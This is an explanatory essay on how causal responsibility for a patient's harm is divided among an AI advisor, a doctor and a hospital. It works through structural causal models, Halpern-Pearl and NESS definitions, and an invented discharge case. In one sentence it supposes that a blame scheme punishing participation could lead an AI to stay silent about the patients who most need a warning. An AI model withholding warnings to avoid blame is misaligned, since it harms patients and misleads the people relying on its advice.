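# Dividing Causal Responsibility for Harm among People, AI Advisors and Organizations

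## The problem and a worked case

Dividing causal responsibility means working out how much each of several parties contributed to one outcome. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued over how to do this, and AI systems that give advice have added a new version of the problem. Suppose an AI system reads a patient's data and recommends sending her home. A doctor agrees and discharges her, under rules the hospital set when it bought the system. The patient turns out to be seriously ill and comes to harm. The AI is the *advisor*, the doctor is the *decider*, and the hospital, which put the AI in place and set the terms of its use, is the *deployer*. All three contributed to the harm, but there is no agreed way to weigh a recommendation against a decision, or either against a rule.

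Courts faced this arrangement before modern AI. In 2015 a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, examined Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old whose father had died of a congenital heart defect, using a screening program licensed from HeartWise. The clinic sent its measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked the heart ultrasound as normal. By his mother's account, a nurse practitioner then told Sampson that he had a clean bill of health. He died less than three weeks later of a congenital heart condition. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* (2023), the Supreme Court of Alabama rejected his widow's negligence claim against HeartWise, in part because her complaint was about the interpretation of the results, which was not HeartWise's job. The court revived her fraud claim against HeartWise and, on procedural grounds, her negligence claim against the clinic and its two doctors.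 It was deciding only which claims could go forward, so it did not have to divide responsibility for the death.

American medicine now faces this question. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants laws to protect doctors when AI products injure patients, and wants hospitals and vendors to be liable for errors when doctors are required to use a product. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that the health care provider is still liable for the harm in most US states. There are few precedents, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026).

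### Causal responsibility, moral blame and legal liability

Much of the confusion in such disputes arises because "responsible" has several senses. *Causal responsibility* concerns who or what caused the harm. *Moral blame* is a judgment of a party's conduct that depends on what it knew or should have known, what it intended and what else it could have done. *Legal liability* concerns whom the law will punish or require to pay, under rules that also serve other purposes, such as compensating victims.

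A person can be responsible for a harm in one sense but not in another. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment caused the death, but if the doctor had no idea of the side effect, perhaps nobody should blame him. Halpern adds that a court may care less about what the doctor knew than about what he should have known. The philosopher Sander Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, imagines an assassin who fires just after the victim has collapsed from another man's bullet. Beckers holds that the late assassin did not cause the death, though his act was still blameworthy. A ship's captain, because of his role, answers for everything that happens on board, whether or not he caused it.

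Most formal work starts with causation and adds further conditions. Beckers requires three things before an agent is responsible for an outcome: the agent had control over the act, the act caused the outcome, and the agent believed that some other act would have avoided the responsibility. In his view, blame also depends on how good or bad the outcome was and how burdensome the alternatives would have been. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, are also cautious about their own measures, which leave out intentions. Their example is President Truman, who was unquestionably partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly is a separate question that depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed.

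The law does not limit causes to human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, companies, animals, motor vehicles and even fire can do damage in the legal sense, so the concept of a cause does not exclude a hospital or a piece of software. Fault is broader than causation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study in which mock jurors divided fault for harms involving AI, gave them four factors to consider: whether a party contributed causally to the harm, whether it did so intentionally, whether it should have prevented the harm because of its role, a promise or a warning, and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. Only the first factor concerns causation. The study also treated the AI system and its deployer as a single party, which is convenient for a jury but hides the difference between bad advice from the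 system and a bad rule set by the deployer.

### Structural causal models and the but-for test

Describing causal responsibility exactly requires a way to write down what depends on what. Most formal accounts use *structural causal models*, which grew out of work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in the 1990s. These models consist of variables and equations. Each variable stands for something that could have turned out differently, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others.

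Halpern introduces the idea with a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes, MD is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. Each is otherwise 0. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD), the larger of the two values. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD), the smaller of the two. The equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. Lightning and matches determine whether there is a fire, but starting a fire some other way does not change whether lightning struck or an arsonist dropped a match.

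Background variables represent factors outside the model, such as whatever makes the lightning strike or the arsonist turn up. An assignment of values to these variables is called a *context*. If the equations contain no loops, the context and the equations together determine the value of every other variable. We can calculate these values in order, starting with the variables that depend only on the background.

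An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and leaves every other equation as it is. To find out what would have happened without the match, one replaces the equation for MD with MD = 0 and solves again. The wet forest then doesn't burn, but the dry forest still burns if lightning also struck.

This gives an exact form to the oldest test of causation in law. An event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if both occurred and, in the same context, intervening to replace the event with some alternative would prevent the outcome. The test often works well. In the wet forest, both the lightning and the match qualify as causes, which seems right, but the test doesn't determine how to divide responsibility for the fire between them.

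The test breaks down when two events are each enough for the outcome. Beckers takes an example from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, in which two snipers fire at the same victim and both bullets pierce his heart at exactly the same moment. Let A₁ and A₂ be 1 if the first and the second sniper shoot, and let V be 1 if the victim dies. The whole model is one equation:

V = A₁ ∨ A₂

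The sign ∨ means "or", so the victim dies if at least one sniper shoots. In the actual context, A₁ = 1 and A₂ = 1, so V = 1. If A₁ is set to 0, the second sniper still shoots and V is still 1, so the first shot is not a but-for cause. Setting A₂ to 0 instead gives the same result for the second shot. The victim survives only if both variables are set to 0. Under the but-for test, therefore, neither sniper caused the death, even though both shot the victim through the heart.

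Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and it also occurs in ordinary situations. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, as Chockler and Halpern observe, no single vote is a but-for cause of the victory, because changing one vote leaves a margin of 10 to 1. A related difficulty is *pre-emption*, in which one event produces the outcome and forestalls another that would have produced it. In Chockler and Halpern's example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken without her throw, which therefore fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle. Both problems can arise with advice from an AI system, because the person who follows the advice may have been about to do the same thing anyway.

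In other cases the but-for test counts too many things as causes. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) describes a tree that falls on a speeding trolley and injures a passenger. At any other speed the trolley would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, so the speeding is a but-for cause of the injury. But many people would hesitate to hold the driver responsible for it.

Refined definitions of cause handle the cases of the snipers and Suzy by testing whether the outcome depends on the event once certain other facts are changed or held fixed. The results still depend on the modeler's choices. Halpern stresses that two closely related models can give different answers about whether A caused B, and that a model with no variable for smoking can never show that smoking caused a cancer. He considers this a merit because it shifts the argument to which model better describes the world. When harm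 follows AI advice, a model that contains only the AI's recommendation and the doctor's decision cannot show that the hospital caused anything.

### The discharge case

The *discharge case* is an invented example, with invented numbers, that is simple enough to work through by hand under every account. A patient is ill and should stay in hospital. The AI recommends discharge, and the doctor discharges her. The hospital has skipped a second check before patients leave, which would catch half of all wrong discharges. The patient comes to harm.

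Doctors discharge this patient with probability 0.9 if the AI recommends discharge, 0.6 if it makes no recommendation and 0.2 if it recommends admission. These rates combine the behavior of four types of doctor, who respond differently to the AI's advice.

| Response type | AI recommends discharge | AI is silent | AI recommends admission | Share of doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always discharges | discharges | discharges | discharges | 0.2 |
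| Discharges unless told to admit | discharges | discharges | admits | 0.4 |
| Discharges only if told to | discharges | admits | admits | 0.3 |
| Never discharges | admits | admits | admits | 0.1 |
| *Total who discharge* | *0.9* | *0.6* | *0.2* | |

Assuming that no doctor reacts against the advice, the shares follow from the discharge rates by subtraction. The 0.2 who discharge even when the AI recommends admission must be the doctors who always discharge. The rate rises to 0.6 when the AI gives no recommendation, and the extra 0.4 are doctors who discharge unless the AI recommends admission. It rises to 0.9 when the AI recommends discharge, and the extra 0.3 are doctors who discharge only with that recommendation. The remaining 0.1 never discharge this patient.

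Real doctors don't always respond to advice this predictably. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors diagnosing a condition of the gullet with an AI's help. In five decisions, about half a percent of the total, an examiner switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one after an incorrect suggestion from the AI. Experts were also more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI's suggestion was correct. If some doctors do react against advice, other mixtures of types could produce the same three rates.

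The invented rates in the discharge case put the size of the effect on the high side compared with two experiments. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In the discharge case, the share of doctors who decide correctly falls from 80% with correct advice to 10% with wrong advice, so the invented doctors rely on the AI somewhat more than even the inexperienced radiologists did. However, the experimenters had made up the suggestions, and the review warns against applying the figures to ordinary practice.

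Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that advice had a much weaker effect on judges. In their trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined whether the judge at a bail hearing saw a risk-assessment formula's recommendation. The formula produced a recommendation in every case, so the researchers could compare decisions made with and without seeing it. By their counts, where the formula recommended cash bail, judges imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. This design can measure the effect of giving advice rather than none, which in the discharge case is the difference between 0.9 and 0.6. It cannot show what the same judges would have done had the formula recommended the opposite, which is what the 0.2 in the discharge case represents. Measuring that requires deliberately giving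 different advice on similar cases, as the mammogram experiment did.

The model needs one equation for the doctor and one for the harm. Let A be the AI's output (discharge, silence or admit) and let D be 1 if the doctor discharges. D follows from A and the doctor's response type, as the table sets out. Let K be 1 if the hospital carries out the second check, and let C be 1 if the check would catch this particular error. Then the harm H is

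H = D ∧ (¬K ∨ ¬C)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Harm occurs if the doctor discharges the patient and the check either does not take place or misses the mistake. The context supplies the doctor's type and the value of C, along with whatever led the AI to its output and the hospital to skip the check. The equation simplifies a good deal. An ill patient who goes home always comes to harm and one who stays never does, and doctors take no less care when they know that someone will look over their decisions.

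In the actual case, the AI recommended discharge and nobody checked, so the probability of harm is the probability that the doctor discharges the patient, 0.9. With the check, half of those discharges are caught in time, which lowers the probability of harm to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With correct advice and no check, only the doctors who always discharge send the patient home, so the probability is 0.2. With no advice and no check, it is 0.6. The same arithmetic gives the probabilities for the remaining combinations.

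| AI's output | Check skipped | Check carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends discharge (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Silent | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Recommends admission (correct) | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the doctor admits the patient, the probability is 0 in every row.

This table does not directly give each party's share. Correct advice would have lowered the probability of harm by 0.7, and the check would have lowered it by 0.45. These reductions add up to 1.15, which is more than the total risk, because either one would have saved some of the same patients.

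These are also probabilities from before the event. After the harm, we know from the records what the AI recommended, what the doctor did and that nobody ran the check. This rules out a doctor who never discharges, and the probabilities of the other types become 2/9 for a doctor who always discharges, 4/9 for one who discharges unless told to admit and 3/9 for one who discharges only if told to. The probability that the check would have caught this particular mistake is still 1/2.

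### What a usable answer must do

A hospital reviewing this case, or a court hearing it, needs more than a consistent account. It first needs one that distinguishes the parties' contributions. A finding that the AI, the doctor and the hospital all contributed only restates the question. A method of assigning blame can have many desirable formal properties and still give no information about who contributed what. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) lists a series of such properties and shows that a method that gives everybody zero blame has all of them except *efficiency*, the requirement that the individual shares add up to the whole.

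The answer must also be computable from obtainable facts. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes an array of numbers with an entry for each combination of party, harmful event and dimension of responsibility. The entries rest on causal facts when there are good records of what each component did, but without full records the array can shrink to a list of the parties. In the discharge case, a log would show the AI's recommendation and the missing check, but not what this doctor would have done without the AI's recommendation. Someone has to estimate that, and no party should receive more blame from an estimate than it would have received had its conduct been fully known. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this requirement *Blackstone consistency*, after the English jurist who thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer.

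Finally, an account must not reward bad conduct. Triantafyllou and colleagues express this as *performance monotonicity*, which requires that a party's blame not increase when it changes its behaviour so that the expected result is as good or better, while the others carry on as before. Suppose the hospital restores the second check and the probability of harm falls from 0.9 to 0.45. An account that then assigned the hospital a larger share of the blame would give it a reason to leave the check out. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) similarly argue that several existing methods assign too much blame to whoever contributes most to a shared task. A party that expects to be blamed for taking part can protect itself by doing less. In a hospital, an AI might then stay silent about the patients who most need a warning.

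## When advice counts as a cause of the harm

Bad advice is not a cause of harm under the but-for test if the doctor would have made the same mistake without it. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of *actual cause* to fix this problem. All of these definitions count advice as a cause when the doctor follows it and would otherwise have acted differently. They differ on cases where the doctor made the same mistake independently, and more seriously on cases where the doctor ignored the advice.

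### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but let us adjust the surroundings before applying it. An event can be a cause if the outcome depends on it once certain other variables have chosen values. The difficulty lies in limiting the adjustments, since with enough freedom almost anything becomes a cause. The two published one set of limits in 2001 and tightened it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then replaced it with a simpler one. Under this *modified definition*, an event, or a group of events taken together, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

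1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we freeze them at their actual values and change the event, the outcome no longer occurs.
3. No smaller part of the group meets condition 2 by itself.

The third condition excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. When a cause consists of several events, each one is *part of a cause*.

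The 2001 definition has a looser second condition, which lets us give the other variables values they never had. For instance, we may suppose that the second sniper did not fire. But if we make these changes and leave the event as it was, the outcome must still occur, even when we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The 2005 definition adds that the outcome must also occur if we make only some of the changes. Halpern proved that every but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions, and that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a full cause under the two older ones.

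The children throwing rocks at a bottle show how this works. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

BS = SH ∨ BH

Billy's rock hits the bottle only if Suzy's has not already hit it. Both children throw, so Suzy's rock hits (SH = 1), Billy's does not (BH = 0) and the bottle shatters (BS = 1).

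To test Suzy's throw under the modified definition, we freeze BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0. Then SH is 0 and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, we set BT to 0. Suzy's rock still hits, and freezing other variables at their actual values does not save the bottle, because SH was actually 1. His throw is not part of a larger cause either, because any group of changes that saves the bottle must include Suzy's throw or her hit, and each of those is already a cause by itself.

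The 2001 definition gives the same answers in a different way. If Billy had not thrown, the shattering would depend on Suzy's throw. If Suzy had not thrown, it would depend on Billy's, but then the safeguard applies. When BH is set back to its actual value of 0, the bottle survives even though Billy threw. Pre-emption is still the standard test for definitions of this kind. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) handles it by holding Billy's miss fixed, as Halpern does.

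These results depend on including variables for the hits. In a model with only the equation BS = ST ∨ BT, the two throws are interchangeable, so no definition of causation can distinguish them. Halpern concludes that a model of pre-emption needs a variable whose value depends on which event was the cause. He compares this variable to the evidence a court would want about which side a bullet entered from. In a hospital, the time when the doctor opened the AI's recommendation could be such a variable.

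The modified definition works best in cases where the older ones rely on a danger that never existed. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Under the older definitions, the antidote is a cause of the survival because they allow us to suppose that the coffee was poisoned. Under the modified definition, the antidote is not a cause by itself, but the antidote and the assassin's restraint together are a cause.

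### NESS and counterfactual NESS

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different solution, developing earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Wright defined a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of that set would not have been enough without it. This holds even if another set was also sufficient. Each sniper's shot is therefore a cause of the death, because the shot is a sufficient set by itself and removing it leaves that set empty.

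Halpern objects that Wright's test depends on the meaning of "sufficient", which Wright does not define mathematically. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking together seem sufficient for her death, and the drinking alone does not, so the poisoning seems to pass the test. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death whether or not she was alive then.

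*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) supplies the missing mathematics with structural equations. A set of facts is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation produces it whatever values the variables outside the set take. A fact is a *direct* NESS cause if it belongs to such a set and the rest of the set is not sufficient. A NESS cause is a fact that leads to the outcome through a chain of direct causes. This definition handles the poisoned tea if the model has a variable for the poison taking effect. The poison never took effect, so no chain runs from the poisoning to the death. The definition also correctly counts Suzy's throw as a cause of the bottle shattering, since her throw led to her hit and her hit to the shattering, and excludes Billy's throw because no chain connects it to the shattering.

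Halpern had already shown in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that a definition modeled on NESS agrees with his and Pearl's definition under conditions that hold in all their examples. Beckers rejects the NESS-based definition because it misses some but-for causes.

The NESS test has a flaw of its own, which appears when Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Suzy's not throwing is enough to ensure that her rock does not hit. Her rock not hitting, together with Billy's throw, is enough for his rock to hit, and his hit is enough for the bottle to shatter. Each condition is a direct NESS cause of the next, so under the test Suzy's failure to throw is a cause of the shattering, even though the bottle would also have shattered if she had thrown.

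Beckers's *counterfactual NESS* definition adds a condition to exclude such cases. An event must lead to the outcome along some path of variables, and there must be an alternative to the event that would not have led to the same outcome along that path or a shorter one using only variables from it. When Suzy does not throw, the path includes the variables for both her hit and Billy's. Had she thrown, the bottle would have shattered through her hit alone, which is already on that path, so her not throwing is not a cause. When she does throw, the path includes only the variable for her hit. Had she not thrown, the bottle would have shattered through Billy's hit, which is not on that path, so her throw is a cause.

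### Advice that the doctor follows

Let A be 1 if the AI recommends discharge and D be 1 if the doctor discharges the patient, with each 0 otherwise. Nobody runs the second check, so we can use the discharge to represent the harm.

If the doctor discharges the patient only because the AI recommends it, the equation is D = A. Without the recommendation the patient stays in hospital, so the advice is a but-for cause of the harm. Halpern proved that every but-for cause is a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions, and Beckers proved the same for NESS and counterfactual NESS. The doctor's decision is also a cause, and neither stops the other from being one.

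In the discharge case, all these definitions give the same probability that the advice was a cause. Given the harm, there is a 2/9 probability that the doctor is one who always discharges. Any other doctor who sent the patient home would not have done so after a correct recommendation, so the advice was a but-for cause with probability 7/9, or about 78%. The doctor's decision was certainly a but-for cause. The hospital's failure to run the check was a but-for cause with probability 1/2, the chance that the check would have caught the mistake.

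Advice can also be a cause when the doctor would have made the same mistake without it. Beckers discusses a trainee assassin whose supervisor will shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee shoots, but the victim would have died even if he hadn't. An AI's advice can play the same role as the trainee's shot. Suppose the doctor reads the patient's file only when the AI has not recommended discharge, and would have misread it and discharged the patient anyway. If B is 1 when he misreads the file and 0 otherwise, the equations are D = A ∨ B and B = ¬A. In fact the AI recommended discharge and he never opened the file, so A = 1 and B = 0.

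The advice fails the but-for test, because without it he would have read the file and discharged the patient anyway. It is a cause under the modified definition, because the patient stays in hospital when we hold B at 0 and set A to 0. It is a NESS cause, because it was enough for the discharge by itself. It is also a counterfactual NESS cause, because without it the discharge would have happened through B, a different path.

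### The same mistake made twice

Now suppose the doctor reads the file before seeing the recommendation and reaches the same wrong conclusion. Either the recommendation or his own conclusion would be enough for him to discharge the patient, so D = A ∨ B as before. But B no longer depends on A, and both are 1, so the case has the same structure as the two snipers.

If we change only A, B is still 1 and the patient still goes home, so the advice is not a but-for cause. Nor is it a cause by itself under the modified definition, because holding B at its actual value of 1 guarantees the discharge. Changing both A and B prevents the discharge, and neither change is enough alone, so the advice and the doctor's reading are each part of a single cause. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, we can suppose that B was 0, which makes the advice a full cause. It is also a full cause under NESS, because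 A = 1 is sufficient by itself. The advice also meets Beckers's extra condition, because if the AI had not recommended discharge, that omission would not have been a cause of the discharge along any path.

The difference between a cause and part of a cause may be mostly a matter of wording here. Beckers notes that Halpern repeatedly suggests treating any part of a cause as a cause. Halpern also sees an advantage in separating the two, because the modified definition can then distinguish a fire that needed both lightning and a match from one that either could have started alone.

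A small change in the story produces a real disagreement. Suppose the hospital releases a patient if either the AI clears her or the doctor signs a form, and the doctor signs for everyone the AI clears and no one else. Let S be 1 if he signs, so that D = A ∨ S and S = A. The AI's clearance is now a but-for cause of the release, because without it the doctor would not sign either. The signature is not a cause under the modified definition. Removing it alone would not prevent the release, and any larger group of events whose removal would prevent it includes the clearance, which is already a cause by itself.

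Beckers takes this structure from Rosenberg and Glymour's story of an obedient gang that joins its leader in shooting a victim. Under the modified definition, only the leader is a cause of the death, a result Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable. Under counterfactual NESS, every gang member is a cause, and so is the doctor who signs. This matters for oversight because being predictable should not stop a doctor who approves everything from counting as a cause.

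### Bad advice that the doctor ignores

A doctor can also disregard bad advice and harm the patient in some other way. In Halpern and Pearl's version of this problem, one man loads a gun for a second, who does not fire, and a third man loads his own gun and shoots a prisoner dead. The loader did not cause the death, but his loading counts as a cause under the 2001 definition, because we may suppose that the second man fired and the third did not. The 2005 definition corrected this by requiring that the prisoner still die if we make only one of those changes. If we only stop the third man from firing, the prisoner lives, so the loading is not a cause.

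Beckers changes one detail: the third man now fires only because the second does not. In a hospital, let F be 1 if the doctor acts on the AI's recommendation, and let R be 1 if he applies a rule of thumb of his own that wrongly favors discharge. He uses the rule only when he sets the AI aside:

D = (A ∧ F) ∨ R

R = ¬F

The AI recommends discharge, but the doctor disregards the recommendation and sends the patient home based on his own rule. So A = 1, F = 0, R = 1 and D = 1.

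Under the modified definition, changing the advice alone does not prevent the discharge, because the doctor still applies his rule. Changing F alone does not prevent it either, because the doctor then follows the bad advice. If we change both, the doctor follows advice not to discharge and the patient stays. The advice and the doctor's disregard of it are therefore a joint cause of the harm, and the ignored advice is part of that cause. By Halpern's theorem, the advice is then a full cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions.

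The advice is not a NESS cause. It could be necessary only in a sufficient set that includes the doctor acting on it, and he did not act on it. The rule of thumb was sufficient by itself, so the advice is not necessary in a set that contains both. The advice therefore cannot be a counterfactual NESS cause either.

Beckers considers it a mistake to count the ignored advice as a cause merely because the doctor's reason for using the rule has changed. If the doctor had applied his rule regardless of the AI, the advice would not be a cause even under the modified definition, because changing A and F would leave R at 1 and the patient would still go home. The discharge came from the rule of thumb, so an explanation of how it came about need not include the AI. Halpern's result has some merit, since good advice would have saved the patient if the doctor had heeded it, but that describes a missed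 chance of rescue rather than a cause of the discharge.

| What happened | Equations | But-for test | 2001 definition | 2005 definition | Modified definition | NESS and counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the advice | D = A | cause | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Advice forestalled the doctor's own mistake | D = A ∨ B, B = ¬A | not a cause | cause | cause | cause | cause |
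| AI and doctor made the same mistake independently | D = A ∨ B | not a cause | cause | cause | part of a cause | cause |
| Doctor ignored the advice and would have used his own rule anyway | D = (A ∧ F) ∨ R | not a cause | cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Doctor ignored the advice and used his own rule only for that reason | D = (A ∧ F) ∨ R, R = ¬F | not a cause | cause | cause | part of a cause | not a cause |

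### Replies on Halpern's side

Halpern usually answers a counterexample by saying that the model leaves something out. In the case of the ignored advice, we can add a variable E for whether the AI's recommendation to discharge was carried out, with E = A ∧ F and D = E ∨ R. This doesn't change the value of D for any combination of A and F. But because E was actually 0, we can now hold it at 0 while setting F to 1. The doctor then no longer applies his rule, and the patient remains in hospital. The doctor's disregard of the AI is therefore a cause by itself, so the joint cause is no longer minimal and the advice no longer counts as part of a cause.

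The same method lets us again count the doctor who signs whatever the AI clears as a cause. We add a variable for whether the release happened on the AI's clearance alone, which was 0, and hold it at 0. Without the doctor's signature, the release would then not happen.

Halpern considers such additions a merit, because a variable for the mechanism shows that we care how the outcome came about. But in a dispute between a vendor and a hospital, each side can add a variable that favors it. In the case where the AI and the doctor independently made the same mistake, if the vendor adds a variable for "discharged on the AI's advice alone", the doctor's reading becomes the only cause and the advice is not even part of one. If the doctor's lawyer instead adds "discharged on the doctor's reading alone", the result is reversed. In both models, the patient goes home under the same conditions. Beckers's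 definition gives the same two answers, so switching to it does not remove the problem.

Adding detail to a model does not always settle whether one event caused another. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) constructs an endless series of models, each extending the last, in which one event is alternately a cause and not a cause of another. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) suggests that verdicts should stay the same unless new variables change the pattern of paths between events, but leaves the exact conditions open. Counting paths is not enough, because in the example of the ignored advice, adding E changes the verdict even though three paths lead to the discharge both before and after.

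Another reply appeals to what is normal. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) adds a ranking of possible situations from more to less normal, which also makes causation a matter of degree. A situation can help show that an event was a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Halpern applies this to a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom was assigned to a patient and forgot to treat him. Without the ranking, the other doctors' failures to treat him would also count as causes, since any of them could have done so. But doctors do not normally treat patients assigned to somebody else, so only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause.

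Normality helps in judging whether the deployer's failure to run a second check was a cause of the harm. If hospitals normally run such a check, or the law requires one, the situation with the check is more normal than what happened, so its omission can be a cause. If no hospital runs one, the omission may not qualify. Normality helps less with advice the doctor ignored. That advice counts as part of a cause if we consider a situation in which the AI gives correct advice and the doctor follows it. By most standards that situation is more normal than what happened, so ranking situations by normality does not exclude it.

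Halpern also acknowledges that normality gives modelers much freedom, since they can defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal. Frequency, moral rules and accepted conventions all affect what counts as normal, and they can conflict. For example, doctors may often overrule an AI in a hospital where the policy is to follow it.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) gives a version of Halpern's definition of a cause that doesn't depend on structural equations. A is a cause of B if both are true and B would have been false had A been false while some other true fact still held. A must again be minimal. This version works in any framework that determines what would have happened otherwise, including David Lewis's, which uses the possible situations closest to the actual one. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian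 Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows that Halpern's definition has an equivalent form without interventions.

The new version does not by itself answer Beckers. Halpern and Pass prove that, within causal models, the new version agrees with the modified definition as long as the further truth only gives the values of variables. The ignored advice therefore remains part of a cause. If we also allow "either/or" truths, Billy's throw becomes a cause of the broken bottle.

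Outside causal models, however, the new version can change the result for advice. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob, who runs away from a bomb that he could have defused with a 100-digit code. Under the modified definition, his running away is a cause of the explosion because some code would have stopped it. In one form of the new version, the answer depends on which code he would have entered had he stayed. For an AI, it similarly depends on what the AI would have done if it had not recommended discharge. In the discharge case, the probability that the advice was a cause is 7/9 if the AI would have recommended admission instead. It falls to 3/9 if the AI would have been silent, because only the doctors who discharge when told to would have acted differently.

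Some versions of the test that asks whether the harm would have happened without the advice allow reasoning back to earlier events. Suppose an AI and a doctor both wrongly recommended discharging a patient because of the same misleading blood test. Reasoning backward, we might say that if the AI had not recommended discharge, the blood test would have been accurate, and the doctor would not have erred either. The harm would then depend on the advice. Structural models rule this out, because intervening on the AI's output leaves the blood test as it was. This seems the better answer for dividing responsibility, since the AI did not produce the blood test.

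### What the choice of definition changes

There may be no single correct definition. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to show that a definition is right, only that it is useful. That leaves room for pluralism about causation, the view that different purposes call for different definitions. In one of his examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, when 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition only the larger polluter is a cause, but legal purposes typically call for counting the smaller one as a contributor too.

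For an advisor, the choice of definition matters most when nobody acted on its advice. Beckers makes causation a condition of responsibility, so under his definition an AI whose advice the doctor ignored has no responsibility for the harm, however bad the advice was. Under the modified definition, the AI could still be responsible, depending on further conditions about what it could have expected. A hospital could still withdraw or correct the system for giving bad advice, since that doesn't require showing that the advice caused this harm.

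When advice coincided with the doctor's own mistake, facts about the doctor matter more than the choice between definitions. In the discharge case, the probability is 2/9 that this doctor would have discharged the patient whatever the AI recommended. If so, he may never have looked at the recommendation, in which case it was not a cause. He may have formed his own view first and been ready to act on either that view or the advice, which makes the advice a full cause or part of one. Or he may have stopped reading the file when the advice arrived, which makes it a full cause under every definition except the but-for test. These possibilities look the same in the table of response types, because the doctor discharges the patient in every column. A log of when he opened the file and when he opened the recommendation would help distinguish them. Depending on what he did, the probability that the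 advice was at least part of a cause ranges from 7/9 to 1.

The hospital's causal role also depends on the model. So far, the context has determined whether the check would have caught the mistake. If we make this an ordinary variable instead, then even when the check would have failed, its omission and its failure together form a cause under the modified definition. Under counterfactual NESS, the omission is a full cause, because together with the discharge it was enough to guarantee the harm. The probability that the omission was at least part of a cause then rises from 1/2 to 1, though the hospital's conduct is the same.

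Even once every modeling choice is settled, these figures are not shares of responsibility. In the original model, the doctor's decision was a cause with probability 1, the advice with probability 7/9 and the missing check with probability 1/2, and these probabilities need not add up to 1. A degree of responsibility is meant to measure how close each party came to making the difference, which we can't learn just from classifying something as a cause.

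## Degree of responsibility as distance from being decisive

Sometimes an outcome depends on one act alone, and sometimes it would depend on that act only if other things had been different. In 2004 Chockler and Halpern turned this difference into a number. If k is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on an act, the act's *degree of responsibility* is

1/(k + 1)

A but-for cause needs no changes to be decisive, so it scores 1. An act that is not a cause scores 0, and any other cause scores between 0 and 1. The changes must meet the conditions of the 2001 Halpern-Pearl definition. Only variables that take a new value count toward k, so holding a variable at its actual value does not increase k.

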